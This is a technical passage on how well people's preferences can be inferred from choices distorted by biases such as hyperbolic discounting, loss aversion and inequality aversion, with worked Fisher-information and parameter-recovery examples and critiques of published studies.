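In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1 or go home, which is worth 0. After buying, the person can either exercise or go home. The effort of exercising is worth −16, and the benefit that follows is worth 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent buys the membership and never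 uses it, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy. Skalse and Abate also include a "resolute" agent, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Skalse and Abate give each type of agent a softmax choice rule with a known noise level. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a situation, so the learner can't detect a change that raises all of those values equally. They show that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to exactly this kind of change. This kind of change generalises the "potential" that limits inference about unbiased agents.

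For an unbiased agent who discounts exponentially, this ambiguity is usually harmless, because the same plan is best under every reward in the identified set, provided that the learner keeps the agent's discount rate. But to help a hyperbolic discounter, a learner would normally need to find the best plan without the bias, and that plan can differ between rewards in the set. The table compares the person in the gym example with an invented second person. Both are naive, and going home is worth 0 to both.

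| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| At the start: value of buying minus going home | 1 | 1 |
| After buying: value of exercising minus going home | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total from buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total from buying and going home | −1 | 1 |

At any noise level, the two people are equally likely to buy a membership and equally likely to skip the gym. Without discounting, the first would do best to exercise, while the second likes having a membership but gains nothing from using it. Even if a learner knew that they were naive with k = 1 and observed either of them forever, it could not tell whether to encourage that person to exercise.

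Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment. They require only that the agent's actions can change the probability of some later situation, and that the agent's discount curve weights the next step differently from the exponential curve the learner wants to use. Then, for any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best plan under the exponential curve. They don't show that this other reward is plausible. They also assume that the number of situations is finite and that every episode ends, because hyperbolic discounting can give infinite totals when episodes don't end.

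Watching the person in other environments or knowing more about the reward could reduce the ambiguity. In the gym example, suppose the learner knows that the membership is worth nothing beyond its price of 1. Then only a cost of 16 for exercising and a benefit of 30 fit the naive agent's behavior. This doesn't help with the sophisticated agent. She expects to skip the gym if she buys, so her decision not to buy reflects only the price, and any benefit fits if the cost of exercising rises with it.

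### When any bias is possible

In Armstrong and Mindermann's extreme case, where the learner rules out no biases, every reward is in the identified set, even if the learner knows what the person does in every situation. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. One such planner produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the reward is, so every reward is consistent with that behaviour.

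Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. Applied to the smoker, they are:

- He wants nothing, and smoking is simply what he does.
- He wants to do whatever he in fact does, and always chooses what he wants most.
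- He wants to avoid whatever he in fact does, and always chooses what he wants least.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the smoker's behaviour. These three contain very little else, so no correct explanation can be much shorter. If we take the true explanation, reverse the sign of everything the smoker wants, and make his planner pursue the reverse of its goals, we get the same behaviour from a program of almost the same length. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes the smoker's real preferences from their opposite.

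These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation had the shortest program, but they would need to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to reproduce complicated behaviour. But even if the true explanation were the shortest, its sign-reversed version would be only slightly longer, and observing more behaviour would not increase the difference.

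A learner avoids the result if it considers only a restricted set of planners, such as those described by a list of named biases. For example, softmax with a positive α never favours the worst option, so it rules out the explanation that a smoker always does what he wants least. But a long list with wide limits can let some of the absurd explanations back in. Suppose the list includes perseveration, with no upper limit on its strength, and the smoker has never missed a day. A strong enough tendency to repeat yesterday's choice then explains his smoking however much he wants to quit. This is very close to the explanation that he smokes regardless of what he wants. A few days without cigarettes would help separate the two explanations, because perseveration would then favour not smoking.

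### What it costs to restore identification

Economists have a good reply to these results, which is that the learner can make stronger assumptions. If the learner assumes a specific mathematical form for discounting, choice noise and preferences, the same choices can often identify all the parameters. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that a sophisticated agent's choices uniquely determine its discount factor, present bias and utilities when the problem has a fixed end. The proof uses the way choice probabilities change as the end approaches. Restrictions on the reward can also help. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, if the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action, behaviour can determine it up to an added constant, as long as the environment meets a further condition.

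Another approach uses something that changes a person's future without affecting what they get today, such as an announced change to next year's pension rules. If the person acts differently now, their response shows how much the future matters to them. Economists call the assumption that today's utility is unaffected an exclusion restriction. For ordinary exponential discounting, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) shows that such a restriction narrows the possible discount factors to a set of separate values, and to a finite number if values near 1 are excluded. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the approach to sophisticated agents with present bias. They find that it usually identifies the discounting parameters, but these are hard to estimate precisely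 because exclusion restrictions don't capture preference reversals well.

The answer may depend more on these assumptions than on the data. Heidhues and Strack give an example in which an unbiased person (β = 1) has five periods to complete a task. The learner is given the exact probability of completion in each period, the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, and the correct δ. Its only error is in the shape of the payoff distribution, which is really uniform. It wrongly finds present bias in all four cases, with a β of about 0.82 if it assumes a normal distribution, 0.76 for a logistic one, about 0.63 for a Laplace one and about 0.57 for an extreme value one.

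The normal version fits almost perfectly, so a researcher with a realistic amount of data would see nothing wrong. Observing the person for more periods doesn't reliably help. In another version, where the person is naive and has a true β of 0.9, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of periods grew.

A prior has a different drawback. It lets the learner give an answer when two explanations make identical predictions, but the learner can't use the data to correct it. In the delayed-payment example, suppose the learner starts out believing that discounting with k = 0.1 is four times as likely as growing doubt with h = 0.1. Both give every choice the same probability, so after a million choices the odds are still four to one. These odds may be reasonable if they come from other evidence, such as a survey of how far people trust such promises, but if they were a guess, observing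 more choices won't make them more reliable.

Clifton uses an example from the ultimatum game to show the harm a bad prior could do. The responder treats any offer below 40% of the pot as unfair. The responder's dislike of unfairness has a strength of 0.15 and their concern for reputation 0.05, but the proposer thinks it 90% likely that these values are swapped. Past games can't correct this, because the proposer can infer only the sum of the two from them. In a final game where reputation no longer matters, the proposer therefore thinks that an offer just above 5% will probably succeed. The proposer expects this offer to yield about 0.855 of the pot, slightly more than the 0.85 from a safe offer just above 15%, and so makes it. The responder rejects it and both get nothing.

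## How much precision is lost with each added bias?

In the delayed-payment example, two indifference points are enough to determine both a constant doubt and the discount constant k if the person's answers are exact. But real answers vary, and someone who demands 15 for waiting five days might demand 14 or 16 next week. If two parameters have similar effects on the answers, small errors like these can cause large errors in the estimates of both.

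### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a set of data can reveal about a parameter. It is large when a small change in the parameter would change the predicted data a lot compared with the noise. Suppose that every measurement has normally distributed noise with the same variance σ², and that raising the parameter by one unit would raise the predicted measurements by a₁, a₂ and so on. The information is then

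A = (a₁² + a₂² + …) / σ²

If nothing else is unknown, a good estimate of the parameter has a variance of about 1/A.

Now suppose the learner must also estimate a second parameter, which would raise the same measurements by b₁, b₂ and so on. Let B be the information about this parameter, worked out in the same way, and let C = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / σ² be the overlap between the two sets of effects. Putting A, B and C in a two-by-two matrix and inverting it gives the new variance of the first parameter:

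B / (AB − C²) = (1/A) × 1/(1 − r²), where r = C / √(AB)

The variance is therefore 1/(1 − r²) times what it was before the second parameter was added, where r, the normalised overlap, lies between −1 and 1. When r is 0, estimating the second parameter does not increase the variance. At r = 0.9 the variance rises about fivefold, and at 0.99 about fiftyfold. At r = 1 the two sets of effects are proportional, so the variance is infinite and the data cannot separate the parameters. The second parameter's variance rises by the same factor, and restoring the original precision takes 1/(1 − r²) times as much data of the same kind.

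### Discounting and doubt at two delays

As before, the person demands 10(1 + kd)/p for waiting d days, where p is the believed chance of payment. Dividing by 10 and taking logarithms gives

log(demand/10) = log(1 + kd) + q, where q = −log p

Here q is 0 for someone with complete trust and rises with doubt. Suppose that each of these log ratios has the same amount of noise. Raising q by one unit raises the log ratio by 1 at every delay, whereas raising k by one unit raises it by d/(1 + kd). At k = 0.1, this is 5/1.5 = 3.33 for a delay of five days and 10/2 = 5 for a delay of ten. So

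r² = (3.33 + 5)² / [(3.33² + 5²) × (1² + 1²)] = 69.4/72.2 = 0.962

1/(1 − r²) = 26

The variance of k rises 26-fold because discounting, like doubt, raises both answers by broadly similar amounts. With delays of 1 and 30 days, the effects of k on the two answers are much less similar, at 0.91 and 7.5, so r² is 70.7/114.2 = 0.619 and the variance rises only about 2.6-fold.

The table shows the standard error of k, which is the square root of its variance, when the person answers once at each delay and each answer has an error of about 10%. The true value of k is 0.1.

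| Delays | Standard error if doubt is known | Standard error if doubt is also estimated | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 days | 0.017 | 0.085 | 26-fold |
| 1 and 30 days | 0.013 | 0.021 | 2.6-fold |

With delays of 5 and 10 days, the learner can estimate k fairly well if it knows how much the person trusts the promise, and hardly at all if it doesn't.

The same arithmetic applies to preferences. Suppose the person fully trusts the promise, but the reward is the concert ticket, whose worth the learner doesn't know. The log of the ticket's value today is the log of its worth minus log(1 + kd), so its worth takes the place of doubt in the earlier calculation. If the ticket is worth 15 and the learner knows k, delays of 5 and 10 days give a one-standard-error range of about 14 to 16. If the learner must also estimate k, the range widens to about 10.5 to 21.5. Using delays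 of 1 and 30 days instead narrows it to about 13.4 to 16.8.

Spacing the delays more widely can increase the loss of precision. If the believed chance of payment falls with delay d as 1/(1 + hd), and h is close to 0, estimating h as well as k raises the variance of the k estimate 65-fold with delays of 5 and 10 days. With delays of 1 and 30 days, the variance rises about 130-fold. How much two biases overlap depends on which biases they are as well as on the questions.

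### A third parameter

With more parameters, the variance of each one rises by

1/(1 − R²)

where R² is the largest share of that parameter's effect on the data that some combination of the other parameters can reproduce. Another parameter can leave R² unchanged or raise it, but can't lower it. If the longer list includes every real bias and the noise stays the same, each addition therefore costs some precision or none.

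The cost of an addition depends on what the model already contains. Suppose the learner asks about delays of 1, 10 and 30 days, and also allows the utility of money to be curved, so that an amount x is worth x^m. When m is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The log ratio becomes

log(demand/10) = (1/m) × [log(1 + kd) + q]

For k = 0.1 and m = 1, estimating doubt alongside k raises the variance of k 3.7-fold. Estimating curvature instead raises it about 60-fold, because stretching the whole discount curve looks much like making it steeper. Estimating both alongside k raises it about 114-fold, which makes the standard error nearly eleven times as large as when k is the only unknown. Three answers can still determine all three parameters, but only if the answers are extremely accurate.

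These figures apply to small errors around one set of true values. The approximation is rough when there are only a few noisy answers, partly because k and doubt can't be negative.

### Trade-offs within prospect theory

Prospect theory is the best-studied example of fitting several biases together. In a common version, gaining x is worth x^m and losing x is worth −λx^n. The exponents m and n set the curvature for gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion. Another parameter sets how the person weights probabilities, and the softmax parameter α sets how noisy the choices are.

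Even a simple choice may not show whether someone is misweighting probabilities or valuing money nonlinearly. Someone who is indifferent between a sure 30 and a coin toss for 100 may treat the 50% chance as if it were 30% and value money in proportion to its amount. Or they may weight the chance correctly and have m = 0.58. Varying the probabilities and amounts separately would help distinguish these explanations.

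Loss aversion and choice noise cannot be separated at all if every outcome is a loss. Suppose that, before loss aversion, the expected losses from two gambles are worth a and b to the person. Their utilities are then −λa and −λb, and the softmax rule gives

log-odds of choosing the first gamble = αλ(b − a)

Someone with λ = 2 and α = 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as someone with λ = 1 and α = 1, because the product λα is the same. Choices between gains would reveal α by itself, and dividing the product by α would then give λ, but only if the person is equally noisy about gains and losses.

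Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they fitted prospect theory to the choices of 20 AI language models and 360 people. In their main analysis, they replaced λ and α with two noise parameters, one for gambles with only gains and one for gambles that include a loss, and used their ratio as a proxy for loss aversion. This substitution makes the parameters identifiable but changes what they mean. A high ratio might mean that losses feel worse, or that the person chooses more carefully when a loss is possible.

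The ratio also can't reproduce the best-known effect of loss aversion, which is refusing favourable gambles. Someone with λ = 2 will usually refuse a coin toss to win 110 or lose 100. The version with two noise parameters predicts that the person will accept it more often than not, however high the ratio is. This is because gains and losses have the same curvature in that version and the two outcomes get equal weight, so the toss has positive value. Ge and colleagues present their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour rather than a mechanism, and report that the standard version led to similar conclusions.

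Loss aversion can also trade off against curvature. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, used a parameter recovery study and a real data set to show that the model can produce loss aversion without λ unless researchers constrain its parameters. If m is the exponent for gains and n the exponent for losses, a loss of x counts λx^(n − m) times as much as a gain of x. For a person with λ = 1, m = 0.7 and n = 0.88, a loss of 100 counts 2.3 times as much as a gain of 100. For a person with λ = 2.25 and both exponents at 0.88, it counts 2.25 times as much. A researcher who used only amounts near 100 could hardly tell these two people apart, though only the second is loss averse as measured by λ. Including smaller amounts would help distinguish them, since at 10 the multiples are 1.5 and 2.25.

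Suppose a researcher already knows m and asks for the smallest gain that would persuade someone to take a coin toss with a given possible loss. If the losses are $50 and $100, estimating both n and λ instead of λ alone raises the variance of log λ about 152-fold. With losses of $5 and $500, the variance rises about fourfold.

Part of this imprecision comes from the unit of money. Since 1^n is 1 for any n, λ describes how the person feels about a loss of exactly one dollar, and answers about $50 and $100 give a poor estimate of that. If the researcher counted money in units of about $71, λ would describe a loss of that size, the same answers would give a good estimate of it, and its overlap with n would be zero. A wide interval for λ can therefore overstate how unsure the learner is about the person's response to losses like those it asked about.

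Researchers often measure loss aversion by offering people a series of coin tosses and recording which ones they accept. Walasek and Stewart found in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task* that this method recovers an individual's loss aversion parameter, λ, very poorly, even with thousands of choices, because changes in the model's other parameters can offset changes in λ.

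The trade-off between values and noise extends beyond losses. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2022), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that strong correlations between parameters are especially likely when a model combines an adjustable value function with an adjustable choice rule. Almost every model that infers preferences from noisy choices has this form. For example, raising m from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the difference in value between gaining 50 and gaining 100 from 16.9 to 29.3. α then has to fall by 42% to keep the person equally consistent when choosing between them. A model that overestimates m will therefore tend to underestimate α.

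Some parameter values are also harder to estimate than others. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* recommends checking how much each parameter changes a model's predictions under a planned design, and does this for prospect theory. For a softmax choice between two options, the information about a parameter is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first option. A choice at P = 0.5 therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one at P = 0.99, if the parameter has the same effect on the log-odds in both. If someone always picks the option with the higher utility, the softmax parameter α could be 50 or 500 and the choices would look the same.

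### Parameter recovery

Researchers can test this with a parameter recovery study before they interpret real data. They simulate choices on the planned questions using many sets of true parameter values, then refit the model to each simulated dataset. Comparing the estimates with the true values shows which parameters the design can measure, and how small samples and limits on the parameters affect the estimates, which the Fisher calculation leaves out.

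Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, ran such a study for a task in which people judge which of two striped patterns has higher contrast. Their model has three parameters. Sensory noise makes the patterns harder to compare, sensory bias favours one side, and action noise is the chance that the person presses the wrong button after deciding. They tried nine values of each parameter, making 729 combinations, and simulated 59 data sets of 300 trials for each.

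Without action noise, the estimates of sensory bias and sensory noise were close to the truth, except when sensory noise was very high. As action noise increased, both estimates got worse. At the maximum, where button presses are random, neither estimate followed the true values. The estimates of sensory bias also became more variable and were too low on average. Sensory noise also distorted the estimates of action noise. When sensory noise was low, the fitted model attributed a little of the action noise to it. When it was at its highest, the model overestimated low and moderate levels of action noise.

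Sensory noise and action noise are hard to tell apart when the patterns are nearly equal, because the probability of pressing "right" then rises with the contrast difference at a rate proportional to (1 − 2 × action noise) / sensory noise. A person with sensory noise of 0.2 and 10% action noise has the same rate as a person with sensory noise of 0.25 and no action noise. Easy trials separate the two, because at the largest difference the first person still presses the wrong button 10% of the time and the second almost never does. But someone with sensory noise of 0.9 gets even the easiest trials wrong about 13% of the time, so those trials no longer show clearly which kind of noise is responsible.

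In the real experiment, Ostwald and colleagues estimated action noise between 0 and 0.16 for their 59 participants, well below the levels at which recovery failed. Recovery figures are most useful when they cover the range of values estimated for real participants.

Parameter recovery can be much worse when the model has more parameters and the task is more complicated. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a person's first choice affects which pair of options they see next, and the second choice may win money. Their full model includes several learning parameters, a tendency to repeat the first choice, and noise at both stages. They simulated 23 participants and calculated the correlation between the true and recovered values of each parameter. When they fitted the model to choices alone, only one parameter had a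 correlation above 0.6. When they added response times, using a model of how decisions unfold over time, the correlations rose above 0.90 for three of the learning parameters and above 0.84 for the tendency to repeat. The parameters for how strongly differences in value drive choices, which correspond roughly to α, were still among the least accurately recovered.

A high correlation between true and estimated values doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a method that doubled every true value would still produce a perfect correlation. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues also drew the true values evenly from the full range allowed in fitting. If real people are more alike than that, the same amount of error would be larger relative to the differences between them, and the correlation would be lower. Good recovery also doesn't show that the model describes people correctly, because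 the simulated choices come from the model being fitted.

### What priors and fixed parameters can repair

When each person provides only a little data, a hierarchical model can use data from the rest of the group to improve individual estimates. It estimates how a parameter varies across people and uses that distribution as the prior for each person, which pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, report that this made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did.

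This can be a real improvement, but the learner may not have found out much more about the individual. Suppose k varies across people with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With delays of 5 and 10 days and unknown doubt, a person's own answers give k with a standard error of 0.085. If the learner knows the group's distribution and treats the errors as normal, the usual formula gives those answers a weight of

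0.03² / (0.03² + 0.085²) = 0.11

The other 89% of the weight goes to the group average. This accounts for most of the fall in standard error from 0.085 to 0.028, since a learner that estimated 0.1 for everyone, whatever their answers, would have an error of 0.03. With delays of 1 and 30 days, the person's own answers get 66% of the weight and the error falls to 0.017. Agreement between repeated estimates doesn't show that they reflect the person's answers, because a method that gave everyone the group average would also produce the same estimate each time.

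Pooling data across people also can't separate parameters that no individual's choices can separate. If everyone in a study chooses only between losses, the data determine only the product of λ and α, both for each person and for the whole group. A hierarchical model still produces an average for each parameter, but the prior determines how the product is divided between them.

The questions that people answer therefore matter more than the method of pooling. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) allows different levels of noise for gains, losses and mixed gambles. If such a model also includes λ, choices between pure losses can't help estimate λ, even with data on gains, because the noise for losses is a separate unknown. Mixed gambles can still help, because λ affects whether a person accepts a gamble more than half the time, and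 noise alone can't change that.

A researcher can also fix a parameter instead of estimating it, for example by assuming that gains and losses have the same curvature. A loss then counts λ times as much as an equal gain at every amount, so λ has one clear meaning. But if the two curvatures differ, the estimate of λ will include part of that difference.

Researchers may also fix the choice noise when they have little data per person. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, studied a ten-round game in which an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player. Their earlier model used the same noise parameter for everyone. The new version allowed four possible values and also included risk aversion and irritability, with seven parameters fitted to ten choices per person. Fixing the noise leaves one fewer parameter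 to estimate, but an unusually erratic player may then appear irritable or averse to risk.

Fixing a parameter at the wrong value can make a wrong estimate look precise. Take the earlier case of someone with k = 0.04 who thinks the chance of payment is 0.8. A learner that fixes the chance at 1 will estimate k at about 0.082 from this person's demands at five and ten days, which is about twice the true value. If the learner assumes 10% noise in each answer, as before, it will report a standard error of only about 0.015, so the true value is nearly three standard errors from the estimate.

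## Why do inferred preferences change when a bias is added or left out?

A learner that leaves a bias out of its model in effect fixes that bias at zero. If the person does have the bias, it still affects the recorded choices. The learner then fits the remaining parameters to those choices as closely as it can, and the resulting values are usually not the true ones. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, because the learner already has the best fit its model allows.

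### How other parameters make up for a missing bias

Suppose someone with k = 0.1 puts the chance of payment at 0.8. Instead of 10 now, this person demands 18.75 in five days or 25 in ten. A learner that assumes the person fully trusts the payment will come must attribute both answers to discounting. The five-day answer alone would imply k = 0.175, and the ten-day answer k = 0.15. Fitting both by least squares on the log ratios gives about 0.158, so the person seems to discount much more steeply than they do.

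A first-order formula gives the approximate size of this shift. As before, a₁, a₂ and so on are the effects of the kept parameter on the measurements, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those of the omitted one. If the omitted parameter's true value is δ above the value that the learner assumes, the measurements will be b₁δ, b₂δ and so on higher than the learner expects. Least squares finds the change in the kept parameter whose effects come closest to these:

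shift ≈ δ × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …) = δ × C/A

A is again the information about the kept parameter, and C is the overlap. In this example, δ is −log 0.8, or 0.223. At delays of 5 and 10 days, k has effects of 3.33 and 5, and doubt has an effect of 1 at both. So

shift ≈ 0.223 × 8.33/36.1 = 0.051

The formula therefore predicts an estimate of about 0.151. The exact answer is slightly higher because log(1 + kd) flattens as k grows, so k has to rise further to have the same effect.

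If the two parameters' effects don't overlap, C is zero and leaving one out does not shift the other. If they tend to move the answers in opposite directions, the shift is negative. The overlap also determines how much of the omitted effect shows up as a poor fit. With delays of 5 and 10 days, r² was 0.962, so a change in k can imitate about 96% of the effect of doubt, measured in squared log ratios, and only the other 4% worsens the fit.

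The table compares what the person really demands with what the learner predicts after fitting k to the answers at five and ten days.

| Delay | Amount demanded | Amount predicted without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13.75 | 11.6 |
| 5 days | 18.75 | 17.9 |
| 10 days | 25 | 25.8 |
| 30 days | 50 | 57.5 |
| 60 days | 87.5 | 105 |

The learner's predictions are within 5% of the truth at the two delays it observed, so a handful of answers would not reveal a problem if each has an error of about 10%. Its predictions are 15% too high at 30 days and 20% too high at 60 days.

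The best-fitting k also depends on which delays the questions ask about. If the same person answers questions about delays of 1 and 30 days, the model that omits doubt gives k = 0.138 instead of 0.158. Two researchers could therefore fit the same model to the same person, with unlimited data, and still disagree about k because they asked about different delays.

A missing bias can distort inferred preferences in the same way. Suppose a concert ticket is worth 15 to this person, but they discount delayed rewards and doubt that a promised ticket will arrive. A promise of the ticket in five days is worth 8 to them today, and a promise of it in ten days is worth 6. A learner that allows for neither doubt nor discounting estimates the ticket's worth at about 6.9. Adding discounting raises the estimate to 12, and the model fits both answers perfectly. If the learner is then given the person's belief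 that the chance of delivery is 0.8, the estimate rises to 15 without improving the fit. Adding a bias can also reverse the inferred order of preference, as allowing for temptation did with the three lunches.

### Impatience or curved utility

Economists ran into this problem when they measured how impatient people are. A typical experiment offers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. If someone is indifferent between 100 now and 128 in a year, the simplest reading is a discount rate of 28% a year. But Andersen, Harrison and colleagues explain in *Discounting Behavior* (2014) that a discount rate applies to utility, not money. If an amount x is worth x^0.4 to this person, 128 is worth only 10.4% more than 100, so the discount rate is about 10%.

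Choices between dated sums can't easily show which reading is right, because curvature and discounting affect them so similarly. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, therefore measured attitudes to risk and delay together in a sample of Danish adults. Choices between lotteries that pay out at the same time depend on curvature but not discounting, while choices between dated sums depend on both. Fitting both kinds of choice with one likelihood lets the lotteries determine the curvature, and the dated sums then determine the discount rate.

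The participants were generally averse to risk, which in this model means their utility was curved. With this curvature included, the estimated discount rate was about 10% a year. Harrison, Lau and Williams had estimated 28% in Denmark in 2002 without correcting for curvature. The two experiments weren't identical, so curvature may not explain the whole difference. Curvature is part of a person's preferences, not a bias, but leaving it out has the same kind of effect as leaving out a bias, and here the omission made people look more impatient.

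The correction itself assumes that the same utility curve applies to lotteries and to payments over time. Someone with an exponent of 0.4 would accept about 18 for certain in place of a 50% chance of 100. If this person also treats a 50% chance as if it were 30%, the same answer implies an exponent of about 0.69, and indifference between 100 now and 128 in a year then implies a discount rate of about 19%. Leaving probability weighting out of the lottery model would therefore make the person look more patient than they are.

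### Altruism, envy and guilt

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025, revised 2026) compared a much larger range of models. It studied competing motives rather than biases, but the mechanism is the same. If a model leaves out a motive that affects people's choices, its estimates of the other motives shift to compensate.

In a standard dictator game, one person divides a fixed sum with another. Up to an even split, every unit given away both benefits the other person and reduces the gap between them, so giving could reflect either altruism or a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two allocations, such as 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player, or 3 for each. They drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. The 73 participants were students who met repeatedly in groups of four to eight. They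 took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices, with eight seconds for each response and about 120 responses per person.

The researchers then fitted 526 utility functions, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. The best one has seven parameters. For an allocation A, it is

U(A) = s × (own gain)^m₁ + a × (other's gain)^m₂ − e × (shortfall)^m₃ − g × (lead)^m₃

Each player's gain is how much more that player gets from A than from the alternative. The shortfall is how far the chooser is behind the other player under A, and the lead is how far the chooser is ahead. The weights s, a, e and g stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, where "guilt" means only a dislike of being ahead.

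Stanley and colleagues ranked the functions by BIC, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Researchers often treat a difference of 10 as decisive. Stanley and colleagues report that fixing self-interest at one raises BIC by about 135 points, using a single exponent by 193, merging envy and guilt by 233, and removing altruism by 442.

The figure for altruism may include the effects of other changes. It is the gap between the winning function and the best three-parameter function, which has no altruism term but also fixes self-interest, uses a single exponent and measures payoffs from a reference point. Removing only altruism and its exponent would leave five parameters and worsen the score by at least 188 points, because the best five-parameter function was that far behind the winner. The researchers also compared 178 pairs of functions that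 differed only in whether they included altruism. Including it improved the score by 448 points on average, with a median of 305.

In the winning function, guilt outweighed envy, with average weights of 0.26 and 0.02, and guilt was larger for 68% of the students. This reverses the order in the best-known model of inequality aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the earlier order came partly from narrow sets of payoffs and from utility functions that left out altruism or required envy to be at least as strong as guilt.

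But a simple version of the function shows how fragile such comparisons can be. Remove the exponents and use plain payoffs:

U = s × own payoff + a × other's payoff − e × shortfall − g × lead

Now add any number c to self-interest and guilt, and subtract it from altruism and envy. The utility of every allocation stays the same. For example, these two people value every allocation equally:

| | First person | Second person |
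|---|---|---|
| Self-interest s | 1 | 1.2 |
| Altruism a | 0.2 | 0 |
| Envy e | 0.2 | 0 |
| Guilt g | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Utility of 5 for self, 1 for other | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Utility of 2 for self, 4 for other | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first person cares about the other player and dislikes being behind as much as being ahead. The second has no altruism or envy and only dislikes being ahead. They would make the same choices, apart from noise, in all 625 games. In this linear version, splitting inequality aversion into envy and guilt does not make the two separately identifiable, although Stanley and colleagues state that the split does so. The example also conflicts with part of their explanation for the earlier results, because leaving out positive altruism makes guilt look stronger and envy weaker. The omission makes envy look stronger only for people with negative altruism.

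The researchers checked their finding with two simplified linear agents. One had an envy weight of 0.75 and a guilt weight of 0.25, and the other had these values swapped. They scored both against the students' choices for many combinations of self-interest and altruism. The guilt-heavy agent fitted better when self-interest was high and altruism low, and the envious agent fitted better when self-interest was low and altruism high. We should expect this pattern if each guilt-heavy agent makes the same choices as an envious agent with less self-interest and more altruism. In the linear version, the guilt-heavy agent with self-interest of 1 and no altruism chooses exactly like the envious agent with 0.5 of each. The check therefore doesn't provide independent evidence that guilt is stronger.

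The linear version determines how much weight the other player's payoff gets in each position, which is a + g when the chooser is ahead and a − e when the chooser is behind. This fits another of the researchers' suggestions, that what Fehr and Schmidt called guilt may be conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further. Choices in the linear version can't determine how much of the concern to call altruism and how much to call guilt.

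In the winning function, the exponents make separate estimates possible, so those estimates depend on the curvature of each term. The paper's parameter recovery study suggests that this curvature is hard to measure. The study simulated 73 people playing 60 games each for the best function of each size.

| Number of parameters | BIC points behind the winner | Average recovery correlation |
|---|---|---|
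| 1 | 1,444 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 769 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 442 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 237 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 188 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 135 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 27 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.44 |

For the winning seven-parameter function, the correlations were 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt. The exponents on self-interest and inequality had the lowest correlations, 0.39 and 0.37. A further simulation, based on the students' estimates, found little bias in the average for guilt. The group averages are therefore more trustworthy than the individual estimates, if the seven-parameter function is correct.

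That condition is uncertain. BIC added a penalty of about 8.84 points for each parameter. Stanley and colleagues fitted a separate set of parameters to each student but applied the penalty to only one set, so the function with the best BIC was penalized for seven parameters although it used at least 511. If we penalize every student's parameters, the best function has only two or three, depending on how we count the data. The two-parameter function includes altruism but no dislike of inequality, while the three-parameter function includes envy and guilt but no altruism. Which of these motives the students appear to have would then depend on the choice of penalty.

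Even with the lenient penalty, no single function suited every student. When the researchers allowed two functions and assigned each student the better one, 37 of the 73 students were assigned a function that measures payoffs from a midpoint of 3 and weights amounts below it differently from amounts above it.

All 526 functions also leave out reputation. The students knew that they might meet the same partner again, and Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected their choices. A student who was generous to build a reputation would look altruistic or guilty, and one who was punishing someone for an earlier choice would look spiteful. A third of the students had a negative weight on the other player's payoff, which the researchers interpret as spite or sadism, although they accept that some of it may be strategic.

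### Why good predictions are not enough

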